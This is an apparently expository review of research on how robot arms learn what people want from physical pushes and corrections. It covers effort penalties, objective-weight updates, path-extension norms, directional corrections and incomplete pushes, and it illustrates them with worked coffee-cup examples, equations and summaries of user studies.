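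Weak forces offer better evidence that people communicate through contact, because they can't drag a hand very far. Liu, Leib and colleagues (2025), in *Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement*, had pairs tilt a virtual board to roll a ball onto a target. Forces from the partner's movements improved the pairs' coordination, while forces from the ball and board had little effect. The peak force averaged only 0.85 newtons. However, pairs did not finish sooner, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the information in a force is hard to separate fully from its mechanical effect. *Low-force human–human hand interactions induce gait changes through sensorimotor engagement* reports a similar result for people walking hand in hand, whose steps changed even though the forces were too small to cause the changes mechanically.

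A person can also convey a direction without moving. In *Communication and Inference of Intended Movement Direction during Human–Human Physical Interaction* (Mojtahedi, Whitsell and colleagues, 2017), one person inferred by touch the direction in which another intended to move but did not.

These experiments support the claim that people use the information in a partner's force. They give weaker support to the specific calculation in the goal-sharing models, and the evidence that softness affects that calculation comes from two tests with eight people each. In the tracking experiments, all partners had the same target, whereas someone who corrects a robot has a different goal from the robot's. Groups took about 7 seconds to reach 90 per cent of their final improvement, much longer than a typical push lasts.

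### Is a softer robot harder to read?

A softer robot is easier to push, but the human experiments suggest that a soft connection may carry less information. The cup model shows when this would be true of a robot. Suppose again that the person wants the cup 10 cm lower and corrects half the error at a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. Doubling the stiffness multiplies $\lambda$ by four. The last two columns show the error in the robot's estimate of the wanted change if it knew $k$ but made a small measurement error.

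| Stiffness (N/m) | Cup moves | Force | Effect of a 2 N error in force | Effect of a 1 mm error in displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 cm | 4 N | 5 cm | 1.3 mm |
| 100 | 5 cm | 5 N | 4 cm | 2 mm |
| 200 | 2 cm | 4 N | 5 cm | 5 mm |
| 400 | 0.6 cm | 2.4 N | 8.5 cm | 17 mm |

If the robot relies on force, its estimate is best at a medium stiffness, because a very soft arm takes little force to move and the person soon gives up on a very stiff one. If it relies on displacement, a softer arm is always better, because the person gets closer to the height they want. Robots can measure their own joint angles precisely, whereas people in the tracking experiments couldn't see their partner's hand.

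Displacement can also mislead on a soft arm, because forces other than the person's push move it. At a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, 300 grams of coffee that the robot hasn't accounted for lower the cup by about 6 cm. The robot can subtract any sagging that was there before the push, but changes in friction during the push will still look like part of it.

The human results may apply more directly to what the person feels through the contact. Someone holding a soft robot arm feels little of where the robot is trying to go, so they may find it harder to tell whether it has understood them.

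### From a brief push to an instruction

The robot can also use the estimated force to infer what type of change the person wants. TATIC sorts pushes into five requests: guide, yield, slow, stop and switch target. Its inputs include the size of the force, its direction relative to the robot's planned motion, the robot's planned speed and where the person touches the arm. Song and colleagues add the distance to the edge of a work zone, how well the push lines up with the way out of that zone or with each of two possible targets, and whether the next step of the task is ambiguous.

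These inputs go into a temporal convolutional network, which looks for patterns across a short window and uses only past and present samples. The network has about 630,000 adjustable parameters, which is small by current standards. It estimates the type of request and details such as the direction and size of the displacement the person wants, or how much the robot should slow down.

Song and colleagues collected 500 pushes on a seven-joint arm, each lasting between 0.53 and 1.98 seconds, and held back 15 per cent of the trajectories for testing. The network reached a macro-F1 score of 0.904 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.887 to 0.922). An F1 score combines how often the network is right when it names a request with the share of real cases of that request it finds, and the macro score averages this over the five types of request. Switching targets was easiest to recognise, at 0.951. Guide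 and yield scored lower, at 0.862 and 0.879, because people push the arm sideways for both.

The score was much lower, at 0.583, when the only inputs were the force of the push and the planned speed. Adding the distance to the edge of the work zone raised it to 0.712, and adding the alignment with the way out and the targets raised it to 0.841. In 250 further pushes with rearranged workspaces, the full system still scored 0.871, largely because it describes each push relative to the robot's direction of travel. The same network scored 0.614 with fixed room coordinates.

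For the hardware test, Song and colleagues had a robot help a person take apart a desktop computer. The person loosened fasteners and released latches while the robot handed over tools and put parts away. Brief pushes changed what the robot did next. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

Song and colleagues do not report how many people supplied the pushes or whether the network does worse with weak ones, and they did not test pushes that people broke off partway. The network's estimate of the wanted displacement was typically off by about a tenth of the largest displacement it allows, but this is an average over all the guiding pushes in the test. Song and colleagues list the lack of adjustment to individual users as a limitation.

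## Learning an objective from a push during the task

TATIC classifies a push as one of five predefined requests. Between 2017 and 2022, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan developed a method that instead uses the push to adjust the weights in the robot's objective, which can change the rest of the motion by any amount. Much of the later work on physical corrections builds on this method. The method's model of why people push includes their effort, but the effort penalty drops out of the calculation before the robot learns anything.

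### The hidden objective

At each moment, the person's reward is the weighted sum of features minus the effort penalty:

$$r=\theta\cdot\phi(x)-\lambda\|u\|^2$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the features of the arm's current state and $u$ is the push, expressed as torques at the joints. The person knows the weights $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. Bajcsy and colleagues treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Its solution would give the best response to every push, but a robot has to respond while someone is touching it, and exact solutions take far too long to compute.

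They therefore simplify the problem in three ways. The robot plans as if it will know $\theta$ at the next moment, so it never experiments to find out more and never relies on the person to move it. It plans one complete trajectory instead of working out the best action for every possible position. And it keeps a single best estimate, $\hat\theta$, instead of a probability for every possible $\theta$.

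Losey and colleagues used a simulation to check how much the last two simplifications matter. A simulated person wanted a cup carried closer to the table, and they measured regret, the reward lost by not following the best path. On a normalised scale, regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for a slower one that made only the first simplification. This was an easy test because the slower method chose between only two possible objectives.

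### One update on the coffee cup

When someone pushes, the robot first estimates the whole path they would have liked. It spreads the push along its current plan $\xi_r$:

$$\xi_h=\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}U$$

$U$ contains the push at the current moment and zeros at all other times. The matrix $A$ links each point of the path to its neighbours so they move together, and $\mu$ sets how far the path bends for a given force. The start and end stay fixed. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the bent path $\xi_h$ as the person's intended trajectory, although there are other ways to extend a push into a full motion.

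The robot then compares the feature totals of the two paths, changes its weights in proportion to the difference and plans again:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big),\qquad \xi_r^{\text{new}}=\arg\max_\xi\ \hat\theta_{\text{new}}\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how much one push changes the weights. If the push bends the path so that the cup stays lower than planned, the weight on staying low goes up.

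For example, suppose the arm carries the cup across a table between two shelves that are both 40 cm high, and the planner chooses the cup's height at three points along the way. It minimises the sum of the squared changes in height from point to point, plus $\theta$ times the sum of the three heights. The best path lowers the middle point by $\theta$ centimetres and the other two by three quarters of that. The robot starts with $\hat\theta=0$, so it carries the cup level. The person's preferred value of $\theta$ is 20, so they want the cup to dip to 20 cm in the middle.

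The person presses down with 12 newtons at the middle point. If $\mu$ bends the path by 1 cm per newton, the middle point drops by 12 cm and each of its two neighbours by 6 cm. The sum of the heights falls by 24 cm, from 120 to 96. With $\alpha=0.5$, the weight on staying low rises from 0 to 12, and the robot replans.

| Height of the cup (cm) | First point | Middle point | Last point |
|---|---|---|---|
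| Original plan | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Path bent by the push | 34 | 28 | 34 |
| New plan | 31 | 28 | 31 |
| What the person wants | 25 | 20 | 25 |

The new plan is lower at the outer points than the bent path because the robot now gives weight to staying low everywhere. In simulation, Losey and colleagues compared a robot using this method with one that adopted each bent path as its new plan. The simulated person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop after four corrections, while the other robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

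After each update, the robot replans the whole path from start to goal and keeps tracking it with impedance control. Replanning from the arm's current position would be quicker, but the arm would then stop resisting the push. Losey and colleagues point out that people need to feel some resistance so they can tell where the robot would go on its own and whether to keep correcting it.

### Where the effort penalty goes

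To derive the update, Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people are noisily rational and that effort grows with the square of the bend in the path:

$$P(\xi_h\mid\xi_r;\theta)=\frac{e^{S(\xi_h)}}{\int e^{S(\xi)}\,d\xi},\qquad S(\xi)=R(\xi;\theta)-\lambda\|\xi-\xi_r\|^2$$

Here $S$ is the reward for a path minus the effort of bending the plan into it. The integral in the denominator, called the normaliser, adds up $e^{S}$ over every path the person could have produced. It is hard to compute, so they approximate it around the robot's current plan, which leaves $e^{R(\xi_r;\theta)}$ times a constant. The logarithm of the probability is then, up to a constant,

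$$R(\xi_h;\theta)-R(\xi_r;\theta)-\lambda\|\xi_h-\xi_r\|^2$$

The robot looks for the $\theta$ that maximizes this expression. Bajcsy and colleagues note that the effort term doesn't affect the answer because it is the same for every $\theta$.

But the approximation treats the current plan as the best path under every candidate objective, when it is the best only under the robot's present estimate. To see what this leaves out, let $\delta=\xi_h-\xi_r$ be the bend, and suppose that the reward changes at a steady rate $g$ near the current plan. The normaliser can then be computed exactly:

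$$P(\delta\mid g)=\frac{e^{g\cdot\delta-\lambda\|\delta\|^2}}{\int e^{g\cdot\delta'-\lambda\|\delta'\|^2}\,d\delta'}\ \propto\ e^{-\lambda\left\|\delta-\frac{g}{2\lambda}\right\|^2}$$

This is a bell curve centred on $g/2\lambda$. The reward gradient that makes the observed bend most likely is therefore

$$g=2\lambda\delta$$

If $\lambda$ doubles, the same bend implies a preference twice as strong. A costlier push would count for more.

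With the approximate normaliser, the term $g\cdot\delta$ keeps growing as $g$ grows in the direction of the push, so the push alone does not limit how strong a preference the robot infers. A prior, the robot's initial assumption about $\theta$, provides that limit. Bajcsy and colleagues use a bell curve centred on the initial weights, with variance equal to the learning rate $\alpha$.

In the cup example, a person who bends the path by $d$ at the middle point gains $2\theta d$ from the lower heights. They lose $d^2$ because the path is less smooth and, if we apply $\lambda$ to the square of $d$, another $\lambda d^2$ in effort. Their best push is $d=\theta/(1+\lambda)$. With the full normaliser and no prior, the robot would infer

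$$\theta=(1+\lambda)\,d$$

For a 12 cm push, that gives a weight of 12 if pushing is effortless, 20 if $\lambda=2/3$ and 36 if $\lambda=2$. People with these weights want the cup at 28, 20 and 4 cm in the middle, respectively. The update rule gives $24\alpha$ in all three cases.

The learning rate therefore has to compensate for the missing effort penalty. With $\alpha=0.5$, the robot treats the 12 cm push as the full correction. With $\alpha=0.83$, it responds as if the correction fraction were 0.6 and lowers the middle point to 20 cm. In this example, the right learning rate for a correction fraction $k$ is $0.5/k$, so the robot would need a learning rate of 1.25 for someone whose fraction falls to 0.4 as they tire. An engineer who sets one learning rate for everybody implicitly assumes that everybody corrects the same share of an error.

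A harder push bends the path further, but a 12-newton push has the same effect whether the person finds it easy or exhausting.

The length of a push also matters, because the robot can make many updates during it. In the experiments by Bobu and others described below, the researchers wanted 60 updates a second, but the planner was too slow, so the robot ignored further force until each new plan was ready. With a faster planner, the robot would learn more from the same push unless someone lowered $\alpha$.

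Even with a low learning rate, the cup gets close to the right height if the person keeps correcting it. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a correction fraction of 0.6, three successive pushes bring the middle point to 28, 23.2 and then 21.3 cm. The repeated pushes take extra effort, and if the person stops after the first one, the cup stays 8 cm too high.

### The first experiment with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-joint arm. In one task the arm tilted a cup that should have stayed upright, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used only impedance control and always returned to its original plan. Everyone saw the desired path beforehand.

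With the learning robot, people used less total force, spent less time pushing, and got a path closer to the desired one ($p<0.0001$ for all three). They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. They also found the learning robot less work to correct and more collaborative.

But participants did not find the robot more predictable when it learned. They rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response at an average of 4.7 with learning and 4.9 without. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. This matters for inference as well as comfort, because someone who can't tell how the robot will respond has trouble deciding how hard to push.

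The experiment shows that people do less work when the robot remembers a correction. This is as expected, since they would otherwise have to hold the arm in place for the rest of a 15-second motion. The experiment offers less evidence for inferring an objective, because a robot that adopted each path as bent by the push would also have remembered the correction, and Losey and colleagues tested that method only in simulation. The robot also had only one weight to learn in each task, so it did not have to infer which feature the person wanted to correct.

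The results also can't show how much people would correct a robot without instructions. The researchers chose the objective, so participants couldn't decide that 28 cm was good enough, as they might at home. Participants were also asked to achieve the objective with as little physical intervention as possible. These instructions make the two robots easy to compare, but they give participants a reason to push less besides their own dislike of effort.

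### Unintended changes

When someone accidentally tilts the cup while pressing it down, the update rule changes the weights on both features. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. The person has to notice it and push again to undo it.

Bajcsy, Losey and their co-workers proposed a remedy in 2018: assume that each push is about a single feature. Ideally, the robot would calculate how its best path would change if it altered each weight in turn, then pick the weight whose effect looks most like the push. This takes too long during contact, so they assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then updates only the feature that changed most:

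$$i^*=\arg\max_i|\Delta\Phi_i|,\qquad \hat\theta_{i^*}^{\text{new}}=\hat\theta_{i^*}+\alpha\,\Delta\Phi_{i^*}$$

where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the difference in feature $i$ between the bent path and the plan. The person can still change several features during a task, one after another.

The researchers scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 so that they can be compared. Suppose a press changes height by 0.24 on this scale and tilt by 0.10. The robot learns about height and ignores the tilt. But if the wrist turns further and tilt changes by 0.30, the robot learns to tilt the cup and ignores the height. Which feature the robot learns about therefore depends on how the engineer chooses to scale them.

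In simulation, the rule helped a person whose corrections were noisy and who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. This simulated person corrected the robot during an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated all its weights. When the simulated person corrected perfectly, the robot behaved the same under both rules.

The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants used both rules in two tasks. The robot carried the cup too high in both, and in one it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, updating one at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, updating one at a time protected the cup's angle better but learned the height significantly less well. Some presses may have changed the angle more than the height, in which case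 the robot would have discarded their information about height.

In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction when it changed one weight at a time, and participants felt they had less to undo. But they did not use less force or spend less time pushing. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, so some may have tried harder to change one feature at a time when they thought it would help.

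### When no known objective explains the push

Updating one feature doesn't help if the feature the person cares about is missing from the robot's list. Someone who pushes the arm away from their face may also lower it a little. A robot whose only feature is height will infer that they want the arm lower.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, suggest using the person's effort to detect this. If someone wanted only the changes that the robot can describe, they should have produced them with about the least effort possible. The robot therefore calculates $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed all the known features by the same amounts, and compares it with the actual push $u$. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), they give the estimate as

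$$\hat\beta=\frac{n}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where $n$ is the number of joint torques that make up the push. This $\beta$ is the one in the noisily rational model, but it now measures the robot's confidence that its list of features can explain what the person did.

Suppose someone presses down with 12 newtons and sideways with 9, a total force of 15. If the robot's model includes only height, the gentlest equivalent push is 12 newtons straight down. The difference between the squares of the two forces is $225-144=81$. If the sideways force had been only 1 newton, the difference would have been 1 and the confidence 81 times higher.

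To interpret these numbers, Bobu and her co-workers recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told which feature to correct. They could then see what values of $\hat\beta$ to expect when the robot knew about the feature and when it didn't. From this the robot calculates a probability $p$ that a push concerns something on its list, and scales the update accordingly:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

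When $p=1$, this is the original rule. When $p=0$, the robot learns nothing from the push.

The method puts effort back into the calculation but counts only wasted effort. Someone who presses straight down and stops at 12 cm when they want 20 cm has wasted no effort, so the robot is highly confident in the push and still treats a 12 cm correction as it did before. The value of $\lambda$ doesn't matter here either, because it scales every $\hat\beta$ equally, including those from the recorded pushes, and so doesn't change the comparison.

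Bobu and colleagues tested the method with another group of 12 people, who corrected either the cup's height or its angle. In half the tasks, the robot's list lacked the feature they had to correct. In those tasks, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the features people wanted than one that trusted every push ($p=0.001$), and people reported less unintended learning. When the list included the feature, there was no measurable difference. Estimating confidence is a useful safeguard, but a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still doesn't do what the person wanted.

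A missing feature can also go unnoticed if it happens to vary with a known one. In a related experiment, people guided the arm along a whole path, keeping the cup away from their body. The robot had no feature for distance from the body, but some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and from these it inferred with confidence that people wanted the cup kept away from the laptop. A longer list of features makes this mistake more likely, because there is a greater chance that one of them fits the paths by coincidence.

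Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. For example, someone who can only reach the arm from one side may have to push at an angle. The robot would treat the angle as wasted effort and disregard the push, even though it could have learned what the person wanted.

### What later work has kept and replaced

Some later methods keep most of the original approach. *QuickLAP* (2025) still models the objective as a weighted sum of features, the push as a bend in the robot's path, and the person as noisily rational. It also uses the person's spoken explanations, because a push shows what the person changed but often not why.

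*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) has the robot track how uncertain each weight is, rather than keep only a single best estimate. The robot then bases its plans on the features whose weights have low uncertainty. Li and colleagues dropped the assumption that corrections are independent of each other, using the example of two arms carrying a bag.

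Researchers have proposed the most alternatives to the fixed list of features. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, learn the reward from scratch, without assuming the robot knows what the task is about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps a list but lets people edit it in ordinary language. A language model adds missing features, broadens ones that are too specific and hides irrelevant ones.

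Wang and Fitzgerald replaced both the weighted sum and the update rule. They train a small neural network to score motions, requiring only that the corrected motion score higher than the one it replaced. They tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the robot's inferred goals were from the true ones. When they compared the two motions moment by moment, the divergence was 1.57 with a weighted sum and 0.07 with the network. Their method has no term for the person's effort, but it also doesn't need to assume that a push is a complete correction.

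In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) question whether people should always correct the robot itself. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from everything else on the table. They suggest replaying the same motion and having the person move objects instead, so that only the moved objects can explain the change.

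In one of their tests, a cup stood next to a laptop, and only the laptop mattered. No model could distinguish the two objects based on the robot's movements, but one could when the laptop moved and the robot's path stayed the same. The researchers produced these examples themselves in a virtual scene and have not yet tested the idea with users. Moving a laptop also takes effort, so people may well stop as soon as it is just far enough away.

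## Reconstructing the intended motion from an incomplete correction

A press on the cup shows the robot where one point of its path should be, or at most a short stretch. The robot has to work out the rest of the path and, if the person stopped early, how much further the pressed point should have moved. A method can handle one of these problems well without addressing the other.

### One push, three paths

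Zhang and Dragan look for the path closest to the robot's plan that passes through the corrected point. If $\xi$ is the plan, $\bar\xi$ the new path and $\bar q_t$ the position where the person left the arm at time $t$, the robot solves

$$\min_{\bar\xi}\ \tfrac12(\bar\xi-\xi)^\top A\,(\bar\xi-\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar\xi(t)=\bar q_t$$

with the start and the goal fixed. The matrix $A$ defines a norm, which is a way of measuring how large a change is. The bend that Bajcsy and colleagues use corresponds to one choice of $A$, and other choices give different paths.

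Suppose the plan keeps the cup at 40 cm at seven points between the start and the goal, and the person presses the middle point down to 28 cm. The Euclidean norm adds up the squared change at each point. Moving any other point would increase the total, so the rest of the path stays where it was.

The velocity norm instead adds up the squared differences between the changes at neighbouring points. A sudden 12 cm dip at one point scores $12^2+12^2=288$. A change that grows and shrinks in steps of 3 cm scores only $8\times3^2=72$, so the robot makes the change shrink linearly from the pressed point to the start and the goal. A Gaussian kernel makes the change fade along a bell curve, whose width the engineer chooses. The table uses a width of one step and shows the cup's height in centimetres.

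| Extension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 40 | 40 | 40 | 28 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Gaussian | 39.9 | 38.4 | 32.7 | 28 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 39.9 | 30 |
| Velocity | 37 | 34 | 31 | 28 | 31 | 34 | 37 | 48 |

The robot learns from feature totals, so at the same learning rate, this press changes the weight on height four times as much with the velocity norm as with the Euclidean norm. Zhang and Dragan also found that wider extensions changed the weights more, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each norm in their simulations.

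Twenty-six people then taught an arm to carry a cup close to the table, over the table and away from a laptop. They named a point on the path and moved the arm there in gravity compensation, up to five times with each norm. The velocity norm led to better plans, although the difference was only marginally significant in one of the two table layouts. People also said the extended paths were closer to what they had in mind and found the robot's responses easier to anticipate.

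Some participants could correct any point, while others had to correct the point where the plan was most wrong. Those who chose freely got better plans, which Zhang and Dragan take as a sign that people have good intuition about where to correct. Oddly, these participants rated the robot's paths lower.

None of this tests corrections that stop short of what the person wants. The simulated people moved each point exactly to its ideal position, and the real participants had seen the ideal path and were moving an arm whose weight the motors carried. The formula makes all three paths in the table pass through 28 cm. If the person wanted 20 cm, a wider extension may lower the cup further after replanning, but it would also do so for someone who wanted 28 cm.

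### Pushes that make sense only together

When a person can't fix everything at once, one push may make something else worse until the next push repairs it. For the two arms carrying a bag of groceries, Li and colleagues therefore score the whole series of $K$ corrections:

$$D(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha^{K-i}R(\xi_i;\theta)-\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|a_i\|^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th push, $\xi_i$ is the path after it, and $\gamma$ is the effort penalty. When $\alpha$ is below 1, earlier paths have less weight, so a person may accept a temporary problem to get a better final path. Earlier paths still count because people won't crush the groceries just to save a push.

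The robot compares this score with $D^*(\theta)$, the best score that anyone with objective $\theta$ could have achieved with the same number of pushes:

$$P(\text{pushes}\mid\theta)\approx e^{D(\theta)-D^*(\theta)}$$

Suppose both arms should move 10 cm to the left. The objective gives equal weight to each arm's squared distance from its target and to the squared change in the gap between the arms. Pushing takes no effort, and $\alpha=1/2$. Someone who could make only one push would move the right arm 5 cm, because moving it further would squeeze the bag too much. Someone who could push the left arm next would move the right arm 8 cm and then the left arm 9 cm. From the 8 cm push alone, the robot would infer only a quarter of the true weight on squeezing the bag, but it would infer theCORRECT weight from both pushes together.

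Finding $D^*$ means searching over the timing and force of every push, which is too slow to do during contact. Li and colleagues therefore compute $D^*$ beforehand for a list of candidate objectives. This lets the robot learn during the task, but it can only choose objectives from that list.

In a browser simulation, 15 people steered one or two robots with the arrow keys. With one robot, looking only at the final path worked about as well as considering the whole series of corrections. With two robots it worked much worse, because even the best possible corrections left a final path that several objectives could explain.

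Nine people then corrected two real arms carrying a bag, five times each. The robot identified the right objective in 82 per cent of cases when it considered the pushes together, 53 per cent when it used only the final path, and 31 per cent when it treated each push separately. There were three candidate objectives, so treating pushes separately was no better than guessing. But Li and colleagues chose a task in which every useful push disturbs the bag. The result shows how badly the usual assumption that pushes can be treated separately can fail, but this problem may rarely arise with an arm carrying a single cup.

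### Using only the direction

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, don't reconstruct a path at all. They ignore the size of a push and assume only that it points in a direction that would improve the motion:

$$-\nabla J(\theta^*)\cdot a>0$$

Here $a$ is the push, $\theta^*$ is the person's true set of weights, and $\nabla J$ is the slope of the person's cost at the robot's current plan. Since the cost is a weighted sum of features plus a known cost for the final state, the condition becomes a linear inequality in the weights:

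$$h\cdot\theta^*+b<0$$

The robot can calculate $h$ and $b$ from the push and its own plan. The boundary $h\cdot\theta+b=0$ always passes through the robot's current guess, because the plan is optimal for that guess and so no small change could improve it. Each push therefore rules out every objective on one side of this boundary.

The robot's next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. With $r \ge 2$ weights, each correction then removes at least $1/r$ of the region's volume. For a simulation with four weights between 0 and 5, Jin and colleagues calculate that at most 55 corrections are needed to shrink the region to the volume of a four-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2.

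When the robot has only the cup's height to learn, the method repeatedly halves the range of possible heights. Suppose the person wants 20 cm and the robot starts with a range of 10 to 70 cm, so it first tries 40. Any downward press narrows the range to 10 to 40, and the robot tries 25. Another press narrows it to 10 to 25, and the robot tries 17.5. That is too low, so the person pushes up, and the robot tries 21.25. The result would be the same whether the person pressed by 12 cm or by 1 cm, so the method is insensitive to under-correction.

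The drawback is that the robot can't tell a light push from a hard one. In this example, even the lightest downward touch lowers the cup by 15 cm, possibly onto the person's hand. People may also have to push back when the robot overshoots, whereas a robot that matched the size of each press would descend toward 20 cm.

Jin and colleagues were mainly concerned with people pushing too far. Methods that use the size of a correction require the corrected motion to be better than the original. If the cup is 4 cm too high, a press of up to 8 cm meets that condition, but a larger one doesn't. In a simulated pendulum task, a method that used size was stable but slow with corrections of 0.0008 units, and became unstable near the end with corrections of 0.00125. A press that stops short always meets the condition, however small it is, because it improves the motion. Ignoring size still helps with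 such presses because the robot doesn't mistake the size of the press for the size of the change the person wants.

Jin and colleagues had 17 people play two simulated games, one with a robot arm and one with a drone. With the arm, 98 per cent of rounds succeeded using the directional method, compared with 80 per cent using a method that relied on the size of corrections. Successful rounds took an average of 3.7 corrections with the directional method and 11.2 with the other. With the drone, the success rates were 94 and 82 per cent, and successful rounds took an average of 3.3 and 12.2 corrections.

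These gaps probably overstate how large the advantage would be with physical contact. Participants used a keyboard, and the size of a correction depended on how long they held down a key. Someone with a hand on a robot arm can feel how far they have moved it, so the size of a correction is much easier to control.

The direction of a correction can also mislead the robot, because people find it easier to push in some directions than others. A moderate skew does no harm. In an earlier example, someone wants the cup 10 cm lower and 10 cm further left but moves it 5 cm down and 3.3 cm left. If both directions matter equally, the robot keeps the true objective as long as $10\times5+10\times3.3$ is positive, which it is.

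But suppose the person finds it easier to pull the cup towards their body, and moves it 5 cm down and 6 cm to the right. The sum is then $10\times5-10\times6=-10$, so the robot rules out what the person wants. The method cannot restore an objective it has ruled out. In the halving example, one mistaken upward push at 40 cm would leave the range from 40 to 70, and no number of downward presses could bring the cup below 40.

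Jin and colleagues let the robot average several pushes before each update. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) applies the idea to learning safety limits and likewise assumes only that corrections improve safety on average. Averaging reduces errors from random slips, but not errors from a person's arm pulling the cup the same way every time.

### Better than which alternatives?

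A robot can also learn from a correction by comparing it with other motions. Mehta and Losey train a neural network to give the corrected stretch of motion, $\xi_c$, a higher score than two sorts of alternative. For each correction, the network minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{R(\xi_c)}}{e^{R(\xi_c)}+e^{R(\xi_r)}}\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{R(\xi_c)}}{e^{R(\xi_c)}+e^{R(\hat\xi_c)}}\right]$$

where $\xi_r$ is the stretch of the robot's plan that the person changed, and $\hat\xi_c$ is a smooth random variation of the correction. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many such variations.

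The comparison with $\xi_r$ is safe even if the correction is incomplete. If someone wants the cup at 20 cm and presses it down from 40 cm to 30 cm, they have improved the motion, and the network correctly learns to prefer 30 to 40. The comparison with $\hat\xi_c$ requires the correction to be better than every motion near it, though not the best possible. One of the variations might have the cup at 28 cm, and the network would wrongly learn to prefer 30 to 28. With variations on both sides, the score peaks close to the height where the person stopped.

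A second press doesn't fully correct the error, because the network retrains on all the corrections it has received. Suppose the person later lowers the cup from 30 to 25 cm. The new data favour 25 over 30, but the training set still includes the old comparisons, which favour 30 over 28.

Mehta and Losey avoid this problem when people rank motions instead of correcting them. They point out that the preferred motion in a ranking need not be better than any alternative outside it, so their formula for rankings leaves out the random variations. A robot that suspected a push was incomplete could treat it as a ranking.

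The robot could also ask the person which motion is better. It trains three networks, looks for pairs of motions on which they disagree, and shows the person both motions to choose from. Choosing between 30 and 20 cm takes no force, so even a tired person could answer. But three networks trained on the same false comparisons would probably agree that 30 cm is better, so the robot would not ask about that pair.

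In their user study, 15 people taught a robot arm one of three tasks with two full demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The resulting motions were closer to the ideal than those of two rival methods in all three tasks, and closer than those of a third in one task. Because everybody gave all three types of feedback, the study doesn't show how well the method learns from corrections alone. The full demonstrations could have made up for incomplete corrections.

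### A push that stops halfway

All four methods can be applied to the same incomplete press. The cup starts at 40 cm, and the person wants it at 20 cm but stops pressing at 30 cm. The robot knows that the correction concerns only height.

| Method | What the robot infers about the wanted height |
|---|---|
| Zhang and Dragan | 30 cm at the pressed point |
| Li and colleagues | 20 cm if the robot has the right effort penalty, 30 cm if it assumes no effort |
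| Jin and colleagues | Somewhere below 40 cm |
| Mehta and Losey | About 30 cm |

Only the method of Li and colleagues can recover the missing 10 cm from a single press. With the squared costs and the correction fraction $k$ of the worked model, a press of $d$ when the person wants a change of $e$ gives

$$D-D^*=-(w+\lambda)(d-ke)^2$$

The most probable value of $e$ is therefore $d/k$. Unlike in the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, effort affects the estimate here, because the robot compares the press with the best one the person could have made, which also stops short.

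As in the worked model, a wrong effort penalty gives a wrong answer, and Li and colleagues set the penalty themselves instead of estimating it for each person. Their robots also chose between a few quite different objectives, so the experiments don't show whether the method can recover the size of a change.

The directional method makes the weakest claim, but a true one. Comparing the corrected motion with only the original gives the robot slightly more information. If the cost depends only on the distance from the wanted height, someone who prefers 30 cm to 40 must want a height below 35. In general, the change they want must be more than half the change they made. The robot could use this limit to check a guess based on effort. The check can catch a guess that is too close to the original height, but not one that is too far from it, since 10 cm above the table also satisfies the limit.

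### Learning the shortfall from data

Two studies from 2026 allow for incomplete corrections without modelling effort. Wang and Fitzgerald compare the corrected motion only with the one it replaced, without using random variations. Their neural network inferred goals well when it compared the two motions at 30 points along the way, but the divergence from the true goals rose from 0.07 to 0.70 when it compared a single average score for each motion. Averaging over a whole motion can hide where the person changed it.

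Wang and Fitzgerald trained the network on the true goals as well as on comparisons, so a robot would first need a collection of corrections whose goals somebody had recorded. The results were about as good for people whose corrections the network wasn't trained on, which suggests that each new user would not have to supply such a collection.

Wang and colleagues more directly model the gap between where people let go and what they want. One network uses the person's grip point on the arm and the initial speed and direction of the push to predict where they will let go. A statistical model fitted to earlier corrections describes where people let go relative to the true goal. The robot can combine the two to infer a goal before the person has finished pushing. The researchers tested the approach on data from 120 people supervising an arm that put shaped blocks into matching holes.

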